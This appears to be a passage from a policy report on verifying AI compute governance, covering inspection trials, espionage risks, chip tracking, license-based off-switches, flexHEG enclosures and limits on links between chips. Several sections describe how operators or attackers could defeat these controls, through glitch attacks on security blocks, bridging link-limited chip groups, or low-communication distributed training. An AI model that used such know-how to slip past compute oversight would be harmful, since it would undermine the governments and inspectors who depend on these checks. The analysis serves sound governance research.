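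*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments on AI chips in which bandwidth limits distinguished training from inference. An inspector can check such limits without seeing the operator's code. However, the operator could train a smaller model within one group of chips, and the limits would slow lawful services that send images or video.

### Trials in 2026

Engineers have begun building some of this equipment. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the hardware engineering firm Amodo describes its pilot, which combines network taps with reruns on a rack of H200s. The rerun method, called DiFR, allows for small differences between two runs of the same model.

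Lucid Computing, a start-up, is running a tougher trial on a working cluster at a government-funded research institute in Europe, where the institute's team tries to defeat the equipment. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* says that Lucid doesn't see the test plan in advance and that the parties agree on publication rules before testing begins. Amodo reports that the team will publish negative results too. Such a trial should produce better evidence than a demonstration by the equipment's maker.

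Lucid Computing also offers researchers free access to a data center in Sunnyvale, California, where they can test power meters, network taps and physical security. According to its *AI Infrastructure Field Guide*, the site had one cabinet installed, and GPUs were not guaranteed. These projects can reveal faults in a tap or a meter, but they are too small to show how many false alarms 2,500 servers would cause.

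A treaty would also need equipment that both sides have tested. Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, describes the field of AI treaty verification as tiny and finds essentially no community working on it in mainland China.

### Could inspectors steal secrets?

A developer's weights may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce, so a rival government would have good reason to send spies as inspectors. Monitoring equipment could also contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage.

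Nuclear inspections partly address this problem by having the host's representatives accompany the inspectors throughout. Baker and colleagues add that both sides could examine the designs of the monitoring devices, take apart a random sample and limit what the devices can transmit. In Cankaya's design, the operator sees a copy of every message that leaves the sealed room. The operator's own equipment retransmits each message to remove any information hidden in the signal or its timing.

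These measures reduce the risk but don't remove it. An inspector's computer could deliberately produce a wrong result, and the fault would leak one bit of information. Cankaya therefore proposes that the parties investigate if faults exceed a set limit. Cankaya also warns that even a few leaked bits could matter, and doesn't specify how much leakage the parties could accept.

The risk of espionage depends greatly on what the inspector has to verify. To confirm that a site is off, the inspector needs the serial numbers, a power meter and sealed breakers, none of which requires access to a model. To check compliance with a rule about what people may use a model for, the inspector may have to examine users' conversations. A government worried about espionage could accept the first kind of inspection and reject the second.

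### Could inspectors miss an undeclared site?

Even if an inspector proves that the reference site is off, its owner could be training a model somewhere else. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate, probably too low, that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide use more than 10 megawatts. An electricity company would notice a new customer of that size, but it couldn't identify an AI data center from the amount of power alone, because factories, paper mills and large hospitals also use power around the clock.

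Smaller sites are harder to find. The same source cites an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts, enough power for ten of the reference site's servers. A developer could spread a training run over many such buildings if it could reduce the traffic between them enough.

Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. Few companies make advanced AI chips, and a missing shipment gives inspectors a lead even if they don't know where it went. Tracking works better for new chips than for those already sold, because inspectors would have to find out who owns the older chips and where they are. Satellite images, suppliers' records and whistleblowers could help find the rest, but nobody can prove that no hidden site exists.

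The parties also need to agree on what happens when the evidence is unclear. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate, then demand more access or a temporary pause. AMC Insights (2026), from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, proposes a new inspectorate modeled on the body that enforces the chemical weapons ban. It warns that that body's seven-year limit on employment drives away experienced staff, and that AI inspectors would have to revise their procedures much more often than chemical weapons inspectors do.

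Negotiators may struggle to agree even on the number of inspections. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that summer banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but still allowed them underground, where they were hardest to distinguish from earthquakes.

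## Building the controls that do not yet exist

Inspectors have to rely on meters, seals and reruns because today's GPUs can't keep a record of their own work that a rival government would trust. Researchers have designed chips that could keep such a record, and chips that stop working when a license expires, but these would take years to develop and deploy. Other gaps could be closed without new hardware, for example if operators agreed on a common format for usage records.

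### Two ratings of how ready the controls are

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, from July 2025, grades technological readiness as high, medium or low. High means there are no technological hurdles. Medium means real-world use would take significant effort, and low means there is no working prototype and important details are undefined.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) sorts 20 mechanisms into four tiers. "Currently deployable" mechanisms are already in use or have working prototypes. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research. Mechanisms that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts.

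| Control | July 2025 rating | April 2026 rating |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centers | High | Currently deployable |
| Restrictions at the data center | High, for a group that includes chip kill-switches, limits on links between chips, and workload classification | Classification is currently deployable if customers cooperate; outside limits on cluster size are near-term; off-switches in chips require R&D; link limits in chips are speculative |
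| Monitoring or restricting through software | Low | No single rating, but operators' records and account cut-offs are currently deployable |
| Locating chips | Low, for methods built into hardware | Near-term in software; requires R&D in tamper-resistant hardware |
| Counting operations or enforcing rules in the chip | Low | Requires R&D |
| Approval of training runs by several parties | Not rated | Speculative |

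The ratings for kill-switches seem to conflict, probably because they describe different things. Someone who controls the building can already cut a server's power or unplug a cable. A switch inside a chip has to work even when the chip's owner is trying to defeat it. The high rating is therefore weak evidence about chips that would switch themselves off.

The two papers rate software differently mainly because they assume different opponents. The 2025 paper warns that software may be easier to subvert than other methods, while the 2026 paper gives its top rating to records and cut-offs that operators already use on their customers. Both views are reasonable, because a limit in Slurm works on customer B but not on customer A, which runs its own scheduler, or on an operator that wants to cheat.

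The 2026 rating for workload classification is weakly supported because it relies on the classifier with 95% accuracy described earlier, which never had to separate training from other work. The experiments of 2026 are better evidence for the same conclusion. The two papers' agreement about chips is not fully independent, because the later paper cites the earlier one's low rating. Both sets of ratings are the judgments of a few researchers, who did not formally survey experts.

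*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also rates how well each mechanism suits different settings. A domestic regulator can do much of its work with operators' records, identity checks and account cut-offs. A treaty between rivals would need on-chip counters, proof of how a model was trained, and off-switches, all of which still require R&D. Physical inspection, which also suits a treaty, is the main exception because it is already possible.

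### What software and agreement could provide

Operators already record most of what a regulator would want, but not in a common format, so their figures can't sensibly be added together. Suppose customer A rents 12,000 H100s from each of two operators for 90 days. One operator reports the maximum possible compute, 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The other assumes 40% utilization and reports 3.7 × 10^25. A common format would have to specify the method of calculation, the GPU model, the number format and how to identify the customer. Operators could identify customers by the legal entity identifier, a 20-character code that banks already use to identify companies.

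Governments could adopt such a format without a treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points to the Financial Action Task Force, whose members agree on common rules against money laundering and review one another's compliance.

Signed logs would make records harder to alter afterward. Each entry would contain a digital fingerprint of the previous one, and the operator would send the latest fingerprint to the regulator every hour. If someone later deleted an entry showing that staff had raised a quota overnight, the fingerprints would no longer match. But a signed log could still contain false entries or omit a change.

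Workload declarations would give the regulator something to compare with the telemetry. Before starting a large job, a customer would state which model it was training or running, on how many GPUs and with how much compute. Checking that a declared training run produced a particular model is harder. In one proposed method, Proof-of-Learning, the developer regularly saves the weights and records which data it used. A checker then repeats some of the training steps to see whether they lead from one saved version to the next. Current versions of this method are not provably secure, and none works efficiently on the largest training runs.

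Model identifiers would help enforce orders against a single model and caps on total training compute. A developer could register a number for each model and have every later checkpoint, compressed copy and fine-tuned version carry a record of its parent. A regulator could then add up the compute used across a model's whole history, or order a cloud company to withdraw the model and all its descendants. Fingerprints of the weights would not link these versions, because they match only exact copies. Identifiers would not catch a thief who removed them.

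Shutdown procedures need mainly a clear chain of command and rehearsals like the one described earlier.

Operators could probably write most of this software within months. Reaching agreement would take longer, because companies would have to reveal more about their customers, and developers would have to reveal more about their models.

### Counting operations inside the chip

A tamper-resistant meter would give an inspector a total that the operator couldn't change. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes a chip that would count its own activity and sign the total with a secret key, much as today's GPUs sign reports about their firmware. Anyone with the matching public key could check the signature.

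The simplest thing to count is clock cycles. An H100 running at about 1.83 billion cycles a second can perform about 540,000 16-bit operations per cycle, so 10^25 FLOP takes at least this many cycles across all the GPUs:

10^25 ÷ 540,000 ≈ 1.85 × 10^19 cycles

A count of clock cycles gives only an upper limit on the work a GPU has done, because the clock keeps running while the GPU waits for data. A meter could also count memory transfers, traffic between chips and uses of the arithmetic units. Someone who falsified one count would then have to falsify the others to match.

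There are three main ways to build a meter. The cheapest is to adapt counters that H100s already have, but these were made for debugging, and software can access them through the firmware. The other two are to spread thousands of small security circuits across the chip, or to put a separate processor in a sealed enclosure with the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests using the existing counters for domestic regulation, where operators cooperate, and the sealed processor for treaties.

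### How a license would switch a chip off

In 2024, researchers at RAND proposed "offline licensing". A GPU would need a digital license for a set amount of work, and would fall to 1% of its normal performance when the license ran out. At that speed, customer A's 12,000 GPUs would take almost seven years instead of 24 days to reach 10^25 FLOP. Intel already sells something similar through its On Demand service, which requires customers to buy licenses to unlock certain features of its chips.

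Each license would need the issuer's digital signature to prevent counterfeiting, a serial number that rises with each new license to stop a customer from reusing an old one, and the chip's own ID to stop a customer from using one license on many chips.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives a more detailed design that is meant to survive physical attacks. Each chip would contain thousands of security blocks, small circuits that each control a simple but essential operation, such as addition or routing data. Each block would work as follows:

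1. When the chip is switched on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it, usually through the chip's owner, to whoever issues licenses.
3. If the issuer approves, it signs a license that is valid only for that number.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key built permanently into its circuits. If the license is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
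5. The allowance falls by one with each operation the block permits.
6. At zero, the block stops its part of the chip's work. If enough blocks stop, the chip can't produce correct results.

The chip therefore stops unless someone keeps giving it permission to run. Petrie chose this design because an "off" signal cannot reliably reach a chip in an unknown, shielded place with no internet connection.

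Each block would need about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. But each block needs its own license, so the reference site's 20,000 GPUs would need 200 million licenses at every renewal. If every block sent a 128-bit random number, each GPU would send out 160 kilobytes. Petrie's estimate is about 10 kilobytes, which would be right for a chip with fewer blocks. Even 10 kilobytes could worry the owner of a site deliberately kept offline, because a chip could hide secrets in the random numbers it sends.

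### What the off-switch could and couldn't stop

Suppose a regulator orders customer A to stop at noon, and the issuer refuses all further licenses for A's GPUs. If each license covers half a day of work at full speed, some GPUs could run until midnight. That is long enough to copy a model out many times, so in an emergency the operator's management controllers are far better. Licenses would be most useful for chips that the operator can't or won't switch off, including stolen ones.

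Shorter licenses would stop the chips sooner but make the site more vulnerable to network failures. With ten-minute licenses, a ten-minute network failure could halt every job. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, with satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices as a backup.

An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. For 10,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each, that means more than 50 million successful attacks, unless the blocks share a flaw. Petrie therefore proposes mixing several designs on the same chip, including some that use different cryptography or none. Auditors would also have to check that no useful calculation can bypass the blocks.

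*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* doubts that 40,000 transistors per block are enough once designers add protection against side-channel and glitch attacks. Side-channel attacks, which read secrets from tiny changes in a circuit's power use, seem less of a concern for Petrie's main design because its blocks contain only public keys. Glitch attacks are more serious, since they disturb the voltage so that the circuit skips a check. But even if the protections made each block five times larger, 10,000 blocks would take up only 2.5% of an H100's transistors. The bigger uncertainty is whether the protected blocks would resist attack.

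### Limits on fast links between chips

Another option is to build a limit into the fast links that large training runs need. With a "fixed set", each chip can communicate quickly only with a group chosen in advance. The US government once sought comments on limiting communication outside such a group to less than 1 gigabyte a second. With an "adjustable cap", chips verify one another's identity and connect to no more than a permitted number of other chips. A regulator could raise or lower that number later.

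An operator can use a command to remove the network partitions described earlier. Limits inside the chips should hold even if the operator wants to break them, but they are harder to build. A chip normally has information about the devices it connects to directly, but little about the rest of the cluster. One solution is to encrypt all traffic between chips and give out keys only for permitted groups. The H100 already has hardware to encrypt traffic to the rest of the server, but it would probably also need such hardware for its fast links to other GPUs.

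GPUs also fail regularly in large clusters, so a fixed set needs a secure way to admit replacements. Link limits are easier to defeat than licenses, because an attacker might need to break only a few chips to bridge groups but would have to break licenses on every chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* nevertheless recommends developing both link limits and licenses while work continues on more ambitious hardware.

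### A guarded processor that enforces rules

The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, called the "guarantee processor". This processor sits between the chip and the outside world and can see the data and instructions that pass in and out. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the processor erases its secret keys and can optionally destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

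Guarantee processors on many chips could combine their records to prove, for example, that a model took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, without revealing the exact amount or the model. They could also enforce rules, such as pausing a large training run until the model passes a safety test. Because the rules are software, the chip's owner or a group of governments could update them. The processor might block the chip if it went three months without an update.

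The enclosure creates practical problems because AI chips need powerful cooling and technicians need to replace faulty parts. False alarms would also be a problem, since each could stop a synchronous training run. If each of A's 12,000 enclosures gave one false alarm every 30 years, A would have about one a day. It is unclear how much the guarantee processor would slow the chip by inspecting everything that passes through it.

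A flexHEG also could not recognize every harmful use, because a program that searches for security flaws does the same calculations whether its user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. Petrie and colleagues also expect some groups of chips to remain outside the system, so the method could govern only the most compute-intensive AI work.

Early versions could be much simpler. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers firmware changes and hardware added to existing chips, as well as new designs. A modified network card could supervise a whole server, and locks, seals and cameras could replace a tamper-proof enclosure. This would probably be enough for a regulator that can inspect the site, but not for one that expects the host government to help the operator cheat.

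### How long it would take

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (January 2024) estimated that leading chip firms could develop adequately secure mechanisms in 18 months to four years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites the same research for an estimate that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If firms started full development at the end of 2026, they would finish between mid-2028 and the end of 2030, and the mechanisms would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

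AI tools may shorten the design work, but firms would still have to manufacture the chips and customers would have to buy them. Governments risk losing influence over chip design if they wait, because they can demand new features only while a few companies make the most advanced chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* sketches scenarios in which this advantage fades by about 2032 or 2036, although these dates are based on rough guesses about the spread of chip factories and new training methods.

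Regulators could use weaker versions of these controls sooner. CNAS suggests starting with firmware licenses, then making chips tamper-evident (an attack leaves marks an inspector can find), and only later trying to make them tamper-proof. Tamper-evident chips may be enough for a treaty with regular inspections, because a government that broke into thousands of them would risk discovery.

As of April 2026, nobody had manufactured Petrie's off-switch or a flexHEG, or tested either against physical attacks, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, commissioned the flexHEG study. CNAS (2024) proposed several American funding sources, including DARPA (the Defense Department's research agency) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

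Congress may add some pressure. Representative Foster plans a licensing bill for next year that would require each advanced chip to verify its license before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

### Who would hold the keys

An off-switch creates a target that doesn't exist today. A thief who stole the license issuer's secret key could unlock any chip that relies on it. A saboteur who destroyed every copy of the key could permanently disable them all. And a government that controlled the issuer could shut down data centers in another country by refusing to renew their licenses.

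Petrie proposes guarding against theft and sabotage by keeping backup keys in several secure places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to sign each license. If any three of five governments could approve a license, an attacker would have to steal three keys to unlock the chips, or destroy three to disable them. Requiring all five would make theft harder but sabotage easier, and would let any one government stop the chips by refusing to sign.

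Sharing the keys doesn't fully answer the political objection, because countries outside the group that holds them would still depend on that group. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls remote disablement politically speculative for this reason, and notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency has no power to switch off nuclear plants remotely. One compromise would be a list of work that chips may always do, such as running small models, whatever happens to their licenses. Another would be to use flexHEGs only to verify claims. Petrie and colleagues argue that this would give governments no coercive power they don't already have.

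The choice between a switch and verification alone depends on what a government fears most. A switch held by one country might help that country enforce its export rules, but few other countries would want to buy chips that had one. For a treaty, verification alone may be more useful than a switch that many parties distrust.

### Nvidia's refusal

NVIDIA publicly opposes kill switches, and no outside researcher can add a security block to its chips. Petrie acknowledges that the plan needs substantial work from the leading chip designers. Intel's licenses show that a company can sell chips with locked features, so NVIDIA's opposition is not evidence that the technology is impossible. But Intel designed its system to earn money from ordinary customers, not to withstand a government with physical access to the chip.

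CNAS proposes rewarding companies with market access. The Commerce Department would promise either to relax some export controls or not to extend them for chips with approved security features. This could be worth a lot to NVIDIA, which has told investors to expect no revenue from China, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The company still made $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October.

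But the offer may be hard to make credible. Congress is moving toward tighter controls, and Chinese customers would be among the least willing to buy chips that the US government could switch off. A legal requirement for all advanced chips would be more reliable than an incentive and wouldn't put the first company to comply at a disadvantage.

### Chips already installed

New designs can't change the GPUs that operators already own. In an earlier paper, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), Petrie proposed adding licenses through a firmware update. Existing chips might support this within a year if they can verify their firmware, block a return to older versions, and store data securely when switched off. Public documents suggest that the H100 can do all three.

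The owner would still have to install the update. An operator under a domestic order might install it, but a smuggler would not. The lock would therefore work best if NVIDIA installed the firmware before delivery. A firmware lock is also more vulnerable to physical attack than thousands of separate circuits, which is why Petrie later proposed the hardware version.

Older chips matter less as companies buy newer and faster ones. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued for four years after the first protected chips appeared, and all new chips had the protection, the older chips would make up less than 4% of the total, though they could still do everything they can do today. At that rate, each ten-month delay in introducing protected chips would roughly double the computing power left outside the system.

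### Training with little communication

Link limits lose much of their value if developers can train a model on groups of chips that rarely exchange data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. For one of these models, INTELLECT-1, the groups exchanged updates only every 38 minutes. An update for a model the size of Llama 3 405B would be 810 gigabytes, so sending one every 38 minutes would require about 0.36 gigabytes a second. A limit of 1 gigabyte a second would allow this even if a whole group of chips had to share it.

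It is unclear whether the method would work as well for a model 40 times larger than the ones those companies trained. A developer might need much more computing power to reach the same quality. Regulators could also set the limit much lower, but that would interfere with lawful work that moves a lot of data, such as scientific simulations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no quantitative study of which limit would prevent the largest training runs while still permitting such work.

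The same paper cites a more sweeping objection from Mueller, who argues that AI computing is simply distributed computing and that governing it would require unrealistic control over computers everywhere. This is a strong argument against relying on building inspections or link limits alone, but a weaker one against licenses and meters, because spreading a training run over many sites doesn't reduce the number of operations. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* likewise expects decentralized training to affect licensing less than limits on cluster size. A developer that spread 12,000 licensed GPUs over ten countries would still need licenses for all 12,000, unless it used older chips without the mechanism.
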